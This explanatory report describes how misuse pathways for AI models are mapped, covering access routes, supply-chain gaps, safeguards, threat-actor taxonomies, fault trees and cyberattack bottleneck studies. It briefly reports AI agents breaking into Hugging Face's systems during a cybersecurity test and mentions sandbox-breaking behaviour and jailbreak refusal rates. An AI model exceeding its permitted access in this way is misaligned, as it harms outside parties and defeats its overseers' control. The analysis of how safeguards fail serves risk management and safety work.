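# How unaddressed misuse pathways for AI models are identified, from direct access to fine-tuning and resale

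## What a misuse pathway is and why some go unaddressed

A misuse pathway is the full route by which someone obtains a capable AI model and uses it to cause serious harm. It has five parts: an actor with a harmful aim, a means of access to the model, a model capability that helps the actor, the remaining steps that need no AI, and the harm itself. Developers, governments and outside researchers study these pathways to find gaps, which are pathways or single steps that no working safeguard covers.

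Large-scale fraud is a simple example. The actor is a criminal group that wants to pose as a bank to many thousands of people. Its access route is a paid account with an AI company. The model contributes fluent writing in languages nobody in the group speaks. The group still needs contact details, a way to deliver messages, bank accounts to receive the money and people to move it on. The harm is the victims' losses.

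Banks, telephone companies and the police can interrupt this scheme without changing the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), likewise describes public harm as the result of a series of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier.

How much the model matters depends on what it is compared with. Uplift is how much a model raises an actor's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools the actor already had. Marginal risk is the risk that a model or service adds to what existed without it, which may include other models. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

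Uplift and marginal risk can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose the group writes to 100,000 people and would defraud 200 of them with its old tools, or 300 with the paid model. The uplift is 100 extra victims, or 0.1 percentage points per message. If a free downloadable model would have brought the total to 280, the paid model's marginal risk is only 20 victims.

Now the developer notices the group and closes its account after 10,000 messages, when 30 people have already lost money. If the group gives up, the residual risk is those 30 frauds. If it switches to the free model for the other 90,000 messages, it defrauds 252 more people, so closing the account prevents 18 of the 300 frauds. If it goes back to its old tools instead, closing the account prevents 90. Moving from a guarded pathway to a less guarded one is called displacement. Because of it, a safeguard can work on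 one pathway while barely reducing the total harm.

### The supply chain

Several businesses can stand between a model's developer and the person who uses it. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude Opus 5.5 on its own platforms and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Each company sees different information about how the model is used and has different ways to stop misuse.

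| Party | What it can usually see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design, training and test results; requests and accounts on its own service | What the model learns, who gets an account, which requests go through, whether the weights leave the company |
| Cloud host | The customer's identity, payments and computing use; sometimes the requests | Security of the stored model, the customer's account |
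| Fine-tuning service | The customer's training data and the altered model | Which data and customers it accepts, whether it tests the result |
| Reseller | Its own buyers, and their requests if these cross its servers | Whom it sells to, what it tells the developer |
| Model hub (a site for sharing models) | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Terms of service, removal of a model from the site |
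| Application builder | Its users and what they do in its product | The product's instructions, features and filters |

The developer knows most about the model, but others further down the supply chain often know who is using it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sets out roles for eight groups in that chain, from providers of computing power to the general public, but does not list resellers separately.

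### Access routes, from chat to downloaded weights

A chat application gives its user the least control. The user types messages and reads replies, while the developer chooses the model, writes its standing instructions, decides which tools it can use and runs the service on its own servers.

An API lets a customer's software call the model directly. The customer can write its own instructions, send requests automatically and in bulk, and supply the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic partly restricted this last ability with Opus 5.5. According to Help Net Security, a feature called preserved thinking prevents API users from editing the model's earlier context. The feature is meant to hinder distillation, the training of another model on Claude's outputs.

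Access through a cloud platform gives similar technical control, but customers sign up with the cloud company, so the developer may know less about who they are. A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model itself with their own data, which may also change its tendency to refuse requests. The altered model usually stays on the service's machines, where someone can still monitor how customers use it.

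Users have the most control over a model when they download its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot cut off access by closing an account, check requests on a server or recall the copies.

Resale has no fixed place in this order. A buyer may get an ordinary chat window or full API access, with the same control as a direct customer. But the developer sees the reseller's account and may never learn who the buyer is.

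The route also determines which of a model's abilities a person can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations must apply for it through verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Claude Security limits the model to a narrower job than open access would, but a reviewer who looked only at the verification programme would miss this route.

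### The main safeguards

GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, groups the safeguards developers rely on into five main kinds. Training data filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. Refusal training later teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifier monitoring uses separate automated systems to score requests and replies, so the developer can block the worst and investigate others. Access control limits who can use which capabilities. Pre-release evaluation measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, which helps the developer decide whether to release it and on what terms.

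Fable 5.2 combines several of these. Its classifiers block high-risk security work and most biology research tasks, and an older model replies instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. These blocks also affect legitimate users. Anthropic says, according to Help Net Security, that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and that the safeguards are as robust as before.

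Only some of the safeguards stay with the model wherever it is used. The effects of data filtering and refusal training are in the weights, so they remain however people access the model, although further training can weaken the refusals. Classifiers and access control work only where somebody runs them, so a model can be well guarded in its developer's own application and much less so elsewhere.

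### Five sources of a gap

Some pathways go unaddressed because nobody thought of them. Customers use general-purpose models in fields the developer never considered, and a list of threats written before release includes only those its writers imagined. Testing doesn't reveal the missing threats, because nobody wrote tests for them. Developers tend to learn of them through an incident, an outside researcher or an investigation into an abusive account.

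In other cases the developer knows about the pathway but has no safeguard for it. In fraud, for example, a message that a criminal sends in a bank's name can be almost identical to one that the bank sends itself, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal would stop the bank too. The developer may be able to tell them apart by using evidence from many conversations instead of a single request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's preparations to release its GPT-6 Astra model, says that to address cyber abuse, OpenAI improved its safeguards' use of context across conversations and widened the context that it monitors for high-risk users. This helps only if the company can tell that the conversations belong together, which is harder when an actor spreads them over several accounts or suppliers.

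A safeguard can also exist but be missing from one route. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported such a case from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). For 11 months, the company's biological-weapons classifiers were off for exchanges with contractors. This left 133 million exchanges uncovered, though that number is not evidence that anyone misused the route. Anthropic was running the classifiers elsewhere, so a review of only its customer-facing products would not have found the gap.

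OpenAI had a comparable experience, though without a malicious user. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's protections into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Listing protections by stage makes it easier to notice when a safeguard operates at one stage but not another. Coverage can also vary by date within a single access route. Preserved thinking, for example, applies to Opus 5.5 API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 but not to older ones.

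Some safeguards are present but weak. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore still failed to refuse 8.5%, or about one request in twelve. The tests used deliberately hostile requests and measured only the model's refusals. Classifiers and later detection provide further layers of defence, so 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers succeed.

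Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much can depend on those outer layers. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Anthropic also judged the model's full cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's and found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity. Together, these findings mean that the classifiers provide much of the protection, and a route without them would carry more risk than the safeguarded product.

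Finally, a misuse pathway can go unaddressed because each party assumes that another is dealing with it. If the fraud group buys access from a reseller, the developer sees a busy commercial account, the reseller sees a paying customer and the bank sees a series of transfers. None of them has enough information to recognise the scheme, and each can reasonably suppose that another is checking. The same can happen with a fine-tuned model if the service assumes that the developer's refusal training still works after fine-tuning and the developer assumes that the service has tested this.

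These faults need different fixes, and one pathway can have several of them. Improving a classifier doesn't help on a route where nobody runs it, and a weak classifier will miss the same kinds of misuse on every route it is extended to.

### What the developers now report about their models

Unaddressed misuse pathways matter more as the models they give access to become more capable, and leading developers have recently reported some large increases in capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to grade dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that designation.

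A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark. The company worried that the benchmark's problems might have contaminated the result, so it built another set from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

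OpenAI says its published benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, and not the default product. The company planned to give advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue. It judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The designation therefore establishes what the model can do, but the danger to the public also depends on who can use that ability and how they get access to it.

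Anthropic's latest findings on chemical and biological weapons are more reserved. Its scheme has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, describes CB-1 as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making, obtaining and using known weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model. These weaknesses limited the newer model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

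The November release of Mythos 5.2 did not change that line. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams worked on research scenarios with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below its Tier 2 for cyber operations, which requires complete autonomy and the development of novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic separately announced that it had met its threshold for AI research and development, which concerns the pace of AI progress rather than misuse, based on the progress it expects from future models.

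Outsiders have questioned how firm these thresholds are. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it. MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in the August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worried that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thought this was a reasonable primary scenario, but on his reading a model that helped someone towards a novel weapon in some other way could remain below the threshold.

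## How developers list the ways a model could be misused

Developers look for misuse pathways by building threat models, which are structured accounts of who might misuse an AI model, for what harm, by which steps and with what resources. Analysts can build one in six steps: choose a harm, profile the actors, break the harm into tasks, mark the tasks an AI model could help with, add every access route and record the assumptions. The bank fraud described earlier illustrates these steps.

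Analysts need to describe the harm precisely. "Customers lose savings to someone posing as their bank" is more useful than "fraud", which covers everything from fake invoices to forged passports, because it specifies what has to happen. They then describe the actors who might want this result. Each actor needs a separate profile because a group of five people with money to spend would face different obstacles from a lone student with none.

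Next, the analysts divide the harm into tasks and ask where a model would help. For the fraud group, the answer might look like this:

| Task | How much a model could help | What the group could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Collect contact details | A little | Lists from other criminals |
| Write convincing messages in several languages | A lot | Hired writers |
| Answer victims who reply | A lot | People in a call centre |
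| Deliver the messages | A little | Bulk messaging services |
| Receive and move the money | A little | Accounts in other people's names |

Analysts need the last column to judge uplift. Here a model helps a lot with two of the five tasks. Analysts separately measure bottlenecks to find out whether those two tasks are what holds the group back.

The group could reach a model through a chat account, an API, a cloud platform, a reseller, a fine-tuning service or a download. If each of these six routes works for both tasks, there are 36 combinations. For example, the group might write its messages with a downloaded model and answer victims through a chat account. Analysts can keep the work manageable by grouping routes that have the same safeguards, but they have to list the routes first.

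Finally, the analysts write down their assumptions, such as that the group can't afford the hardware to run a large model itself. If hardware gets cheaper, they can see which conclusions to recheck.

### The U.S. government's draft guide

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar process in NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary guide for developers. The second draft, released in January 2025, has seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk of deploying it, reduce that risk before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

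Work on the first objective starts before the model exists, so developers have to forecast what the model will be able to do. The institute recommends that they study "proxy models", which are similar models already in use, to find out how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. If the forecast is uncertain, developers should consider testing the new model more often during development and planning for stronger safeguards.

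Developers then write threat profiles. Each describes the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles. A criminal organisation and a government, for instance, might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

For each profile, developers estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They should consider the tools actors already have, how many actors might be willing to cause the harm, and physical barriers such as restricted materials. The institute also suggests that they keep a record comparing past predictions with the actual effects of proxy models, so they can learn whether their earlier lists missed anything important.

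The four elements of a threat profile don't include access routes, so a developer could complete a profile without asking how the actor would get hold of the model. The institute discusses access routes later, when it covers model security and safeguard testing. It also distinguishes unauthorised access, such as breaking into a company's systems, from unauthorised use, in which someone misuses legitimate access. A person who buys from an unauthorised reseller doesn't fit neatly into either category, because they haven't broken into anything and the developer never gave them access.

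The institute also gives roles to other businesses in the supply chain. Cloud companies can agree with the developer on how much protection the stored weights need, and model hubs can monitor for evidence of misuse and report what they find. Companies that adapt a model or build applications on it may inherit the original model's risks, and their design choices can change those risks. The institute suggests that they start from the developer's information and, if necessary, work through all seven objectives themselves. A company that doesn't receive the developer's threat profiles has to work out the original model's risks for itself.

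In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the expanded guidance for the supply chain and proposed five changes, the first on risk thresholds.

The institute acknowledges that a developer may not have the time, resources or specialist knowledge to imitate a serious attacker, and that realistic imitation can itself be dangerous or unethical. Information about some weapons is closely guarded, so the developer may not know anyone who can check its list of tasks. More computing power and training data often improve a model, but developers can't reliably use them to predict which dangerous capabilities it will have. Cheap early tests may also suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

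NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guide, AI 800-1. In December 2025, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, still listed the guide as "in consultation", with no step since comments closed on 15 March. By June 2026, NIST had issued AI 800-4, another document in the same series, but there was still no sign of a final AI 800-1.

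### Describing the attacker

A profile that refers only to a "skilled actor" could describe someone skilled in biology but not in AI, or someone with great expertise but no laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing actors by six attributes, each divided into tiers. The taxonomy is mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

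| Attribute | Tiers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | 5 | Writes prompts in existing products | Achieves breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior knowledge of the field | 5 | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | 5 | One person or a small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
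| Money | 5 | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time | 5 | Less than 24 hours | More than six months |

A profile takes one tier from each row, which allows 12,500 profiles. Nobody could test a model against all of them, so developers have to decide which actors worry them most. They can specify a range of tiers when they are unsure.

Zhang followed an established method for building taxonomies, starting from the idea that the attributes should be capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI. The six attributes came from earlier work on the theft of model weights, biological risks from AI agents, weapons of mass destruction and the stages of a cyberattack. Zhang based the tiers for money and time on data from real cases, and the tiers for the other four attributes on existing theory, such as research on how people acquire skills and how terrorist groups organise.

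Some of those data are limited. The main source on money covers 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, and Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary. The tiers for time combine planning times from 272 American terrorism cases with a report on how long cyber intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. Zhang acknowledges that these measure different things and treats both as rough guides.

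Two worked examples show why it helps to separate the attributes. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with little money but access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five that wants quick profits and has some technical skill but little knowledge of its targets. The two may need different help from a model, even though both could be labelled "moderately capable". The graduate already knows the science and might benefit most from help with planning, so Zhang suggests tests with participants who have expertise. The criminal group needs a model to fill gaps in its knowledge, so tests should measure whether the model speeds up its research.

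The examples also suggest that the tiers are hard to apply consistently. According to Zhang, the graduate has minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer products. That matches the lowest tier for technical skill, but the profile puts the graduate in the next tier up, which is for people who run their own models. The criminal group is in a tier for actors who own and control their infrastructure, although it rents its infrastructure. Zhang checked the taxonomy against the method's own conditions. A stronger check would be to have several evaluators profile the same actor separately and see how often they agree.

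The taxonomy can change how much a developer concludes from a test, but it doesn't settle whether to release a model. Zhang leaves acceptable risk and staged release to future work. A test showing that a model gives little help to novices with a day and no laboratory doesn't measure how much it would help an expert team with six months and its own facilities. For an open-weight release, the developer also has to consider actors who can alter the weights, because it can't withdraw the model if those actors turn out to be a threat. Zhang proposes that developers publish their attacker profiles before testing, so that they can't choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Outside auditors would then check that the tests matched the profiles.

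Many developers give far less detail than this. Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from 12 companies' safety policies and found large differences. Magic, an AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia gave no specific description of the attacker for either cyber or weapons risks. Two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while testing against quite different attackers.

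### Working forwards and backwards

Once analysts know the actor and the tasks, they still have to work out how these could combine. Engineers in other safety-critical fields use diagrams for this. An event tree starts with an event and maps its possible outcomes, while a fault tree starts with a harm and maps the combinations of causes that could produce it.

For the bank fraud, an event tree could start when the group applies for a paid account. In this invented example, an identity check has a 40% chance of stopping the application. If the group gets through, monitoring has a 50% chance of closing the account early. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives three outcomes:

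- The company refuses the application: 40%
- The company accepts it but soon closes the account: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%
- The group completes its campaign with the account: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

The safeguards stop 70% of campaigns on this route, but a group that is stopped may switch to a free downloadable model. If there is an 80% chance that it does so after a refusal or closure, another 56% of campaigns continue that way (0.7 × 0.8). Together with the 30% that the safeguards don't stop, 86% go ahead in some form. Forward analysis is prone to leaving out this displacement, and so overstating how many campaigns the safeguards prevent, because it is natural to end a branch where the safeguard succeeds.

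Forward analysis can also miss whole routes, because analysts draw a tree only for the starting points they think of. For example, a review that starts from customer accounts would never reach Anthropic's unfiltered chats with contractors.

A fault tree for the same fraud has the victims' losses at the top. Below them are the five tasks in the earlier table, joined by an AND gate because all five must succeed. Below each task are the ways to do it, joined by an OR gate because any one is enough. Suppose the group can write messages through any of the six access routes or by hiring writers, and can answer victims through any of the same routes or by using a call centre. Each of these two tasks can then be done in seven ways. If the other three can each be done in only one way, the tree has 7 × 7 = 49 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm.

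Blocking chat accounts for both writing and replying reduces the 49 combinations to 36, and stopping the group from receiving money reduces them to zero. The backward method makes it easier to see alternatives to a model and to find safeguards that don't involve the AI company.

Fault tree analysis covers only the harms that analysts put at the top of a tree. An analyst who starts from bank fraud finds ways to commit bank fraud, and may not notice that the same model could help someone impersonate a victim's relative. A basic fault tree also leaves out the order of events, so analysts can miss a group that loses one account, learns from the experience and returns with another.

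Using both methods catches some of these errors. If the backward analysis includes a reseller as a source of messages but no forward tree starts from a reseller, the analysts have found a route they haven't examined. If a forward tree leads to an outcome that isn't at the top of any fault tree, they have found a harm to add. But the same people usually draw both diagrams, so any route or harm they have never thought of will be missing from both.

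### How well companies do this

Many leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling severe risks. California now requires large developers to publish these frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply them to the EU's AI Office.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

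Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk identification, the median was 16% and the highest score was OpenAI's 32%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored only 47% on risk identification.

Most companies covered two to four kinds of risk, usually including cyberattacks and weapons, but didn't explain why they had left others out. Scores for risk modelling, which means tracing how a risk could turn into harm, ranged from 4% to 41%. Companies could earn credit for methods such as event trees and fault trees. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of causes, and xAI's five-step account of a biological or chemical weapons pathway was the most detailed. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its modelled scenarios were.

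Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%. In its framework, it committed to mapping "the potential causal pathways" to each catastrophic outcome, and gave example scenarios and the capabilities that would enable them. For full credit, a company also had to publish its method, name the experts it involved, list the scenarios it had decided not to prioritise, and justify its claim to have looked for every pathway. Meta scored 25% each for prioritising the most severe and likely risks and for outside review of its risk models. It scored zero on whether it had a way to add the findings of red teams, groups that deliberately look for weaknesses.

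Stelling and colleagues also criticised Meta's commitment to stop development if its safeguards failed. The commitment covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so whether it applied depended on what else was available as well as on the harm. If three companies made this commitment and their models all enabled the same attack, none would enable it uniquely. Each company could then conclude that its commitment didn't apply, leaving the pathway unaddressed.

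These scores measure what each company wrote in one document, its framework. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research published in 2022, but the assessors didn't credit it because it was missing from the framework and they couldn't tell whether it had continued. Companies can also fail to do what they committed to. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results are usually reported. The assessors acknowledge that they checked whether a process was present without assessing its quality, that scoring involved judgement, and that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

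Some companies have explained their choices. Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it thought research on these dangers lacked mature methods and clear threat models. That justifies uncertainty about the risks, but it is a weak reason to stop looking for pathways, because a company would reduce the uncertainty by building threat models.

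Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, after the assessment. Zhang quotes the new version, in which Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider their money, computing power, materials and laboratories. Meta also distinguishes small cells of low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of experts. This addresses part of the criticism, at least in writing, because Meta now describes attackers in more detail than most of the companies in Zhang's survey do.

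### Why no list is ever complete

A developer can find pathways missing from its list, but it can't show that none remain, because it would have to rule out every other combination of actor, access route, capability and outside help, including capabilities that nobody has discovered in the model yet. New pathways also appear after the list is finished, for example when a reseller opens, someone releases a tool that makes a difficult task easy, or another company publishes a model that works well alongside the developer's.

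More testing doesn't solve this problem. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, it couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, a threat it had already listed and tested for.

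Developers can still learn something about how much they have missed. One way is to have a second team make its own list without seeing the first. Ecologists use a similar method, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. If one team finds *a* pathways, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is:

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*

Suppose one team lists 40 pathways and the other lists 30. If 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. If only 12 appear on both, the estimate rises to 100. The teams have found 58 of these, so about 42 are missing.

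The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Two teams with similar training will both think of the well-known attacks and overlook the same obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A small overlap therefore suggests that the list is missing many pathways, but a large one isn't strong evidence that it is nearly complete. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one pathway.

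A developer can make the second list more informative by choosing people who know different things. A fraud investigator knows how criminals move money, and a laboratory scientist knows which steps fail in practice even when the written instructions are correct. Independent experts also have less reason to reach a conclusion that suits the developer's release date. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for outside review of risk models only if the reviewers were accountable for their opinions on the final version, so a few informal conversations with experts would not have been enough.

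Developers can also look for misuses through open-ended red teaming, in which a team explores the model without a fixed target to find what else someone could do with it. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance on testing safeguards, a red team instead has a clearly defined task, such as getting past a model's restrictions to achieve a particular goal. This can reveal new ways to reach a harm already on the list. The institute suggests something similar to open-ended red teaming early in development, when experts could experiment with unfinished versions of a model to look for other kinds of misuse.

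The team needs enough time, access and expertise for its search to be informative. A group with two days and a chat account can't determine what customers might do with a fine-tuning service. If even a well-equipped team finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the team may have looked in the wrong places, so the developer needs a record of which routes and capabilities the team examined.

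The frameworks were weakest on this point. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for its commitments to look for unknown risks before release. Nine of the 12 companies also scored 10% or less for their plans to look for new risks after release, while Meta scored highest at 63%. No company scored above 10% for having a way to add red-team findings to its risk models, so if a red team discovered a new pathway, nothing in these documents would ensure that the company added it to the list.

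## How the weak points in a pathway are measured

Developers who have listed the pathways to a harm still need to know which steps hold attackers back, and whether a model makes those steps easier. Much of the evidence comes from tests of the model on its own, such as sets of security puzzles. The score is the share of puzzles the model solved under the test's conditions. It doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get the model to help, what else they would have to do, or how much damage they would cause.

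A score also doesn't show defenders what to do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a model that is good at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. A company can't decide from the model's high score whether to buy new defences or rewrite its emergency plans. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research that estimates risk itself. Some studies gave only evaluation scores, with little explanation of how the researchers had derived them.

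### A chain of steps

The simplest way to connect tests to a pathway is to treat the pathway as a chain in which every step must succeed. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has succeeded, and so on:

*P*(success) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2, given step 1) × *P*(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a pathway has four steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.008, or one success in 125 attempts. If a model raises the first step from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.0144, which is 1.8 times as high. If it raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance rises to 0.024, which is three times as high. The second increase is half as large in percentage points but has a larger effect, because the overall chance rises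 in proportion to the chance of each step.

| Step | Chance without the model | Largest possible gain for the whole chain from this step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 times |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |

The third step is the main bottleneck. While its probability of success stays at 0.1, the attacker can't succeed more than 10% of the time, even with perfect help on every other step. A test that covers only the first step could therefore show a large gain from a model that barely makes the pathway easier. Gains on different steps multiply, so a model that made both of the improvements above would multiply the overall probability of success by 5.4.

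Defenders have more choice, because halving the chance that any one step succeeds halves the chance that the whole pathway does. So they can work on whichever step is easiest to obstruct, even if it isn't the bottleneck.

The risk also depends on the number of attempts. A group that makes 125 independent attempts at this pathway has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that makes attempts easy enough to repeat can therefore increase the risk without making any single step more likely to succeed.

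The calculation goes wrong if analysts measure each step separately and multiply the results as though the steps were unrelated. Someone who is good at one laboratory task is often good at another. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) allowed for this when they planned the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which had three core tasks. They expected 53% of people without AI to succeed at the first task, 58.5% at the second and 42% at the third. If the tasks were unrelated, about 13% would succeed at all three. But they assumed a moderate correlation between the first and third tasks, which raised the expected share to 18.8%.

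Dependence can also work against the attacker, for example if defenders notice an early step and watch for the next one. A simple chain leaves out alternative ways to complete a step. If the attacker in the invented example has two independent ways to complete the third step, each with a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.19. The whole pathway's chance of success is then almost twice the chain's estimate.

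### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks by asking which stages take attackers the most time, money or expertise. They argued that the main cyber danger from advanced AI is that it could make those stages much faster, cheaper or easier to carry out.

The team began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries, and a large dataset of other incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They divided attacks into seven phases, using a standard model from the security industry.

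Ten security experts at Google then estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010. They assumed a Google security expert of average skill would do the work without AI. The team converted working days into money using a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
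|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 of 13 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools for the attack | 9 of 13 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 of 13 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 4 of 13 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 of 13 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 of 13 | 6.4% |
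| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 5 of 13 | 17.6% |

The last row includes one very expensive case, the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. Without it, the average cost of that phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and the phase's share falls to 11%.

These bottlenecks differ slightly from those in the chain of probabilities, because a phase can be cheap and still usually fail. Sending a fraudulent email costs almost nothing, for example, but most recipients may ignore it. Costs also add up instead of multiplying, so a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would make the average attack about 18% cheaper. Because the team chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, the cases contain little evidence about where less successful attackers give up.

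The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, on the bottlenecks using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates AI security. The model could enter up to 30 commands in each challenge. It solved 11: both of the simplest challenges, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones.

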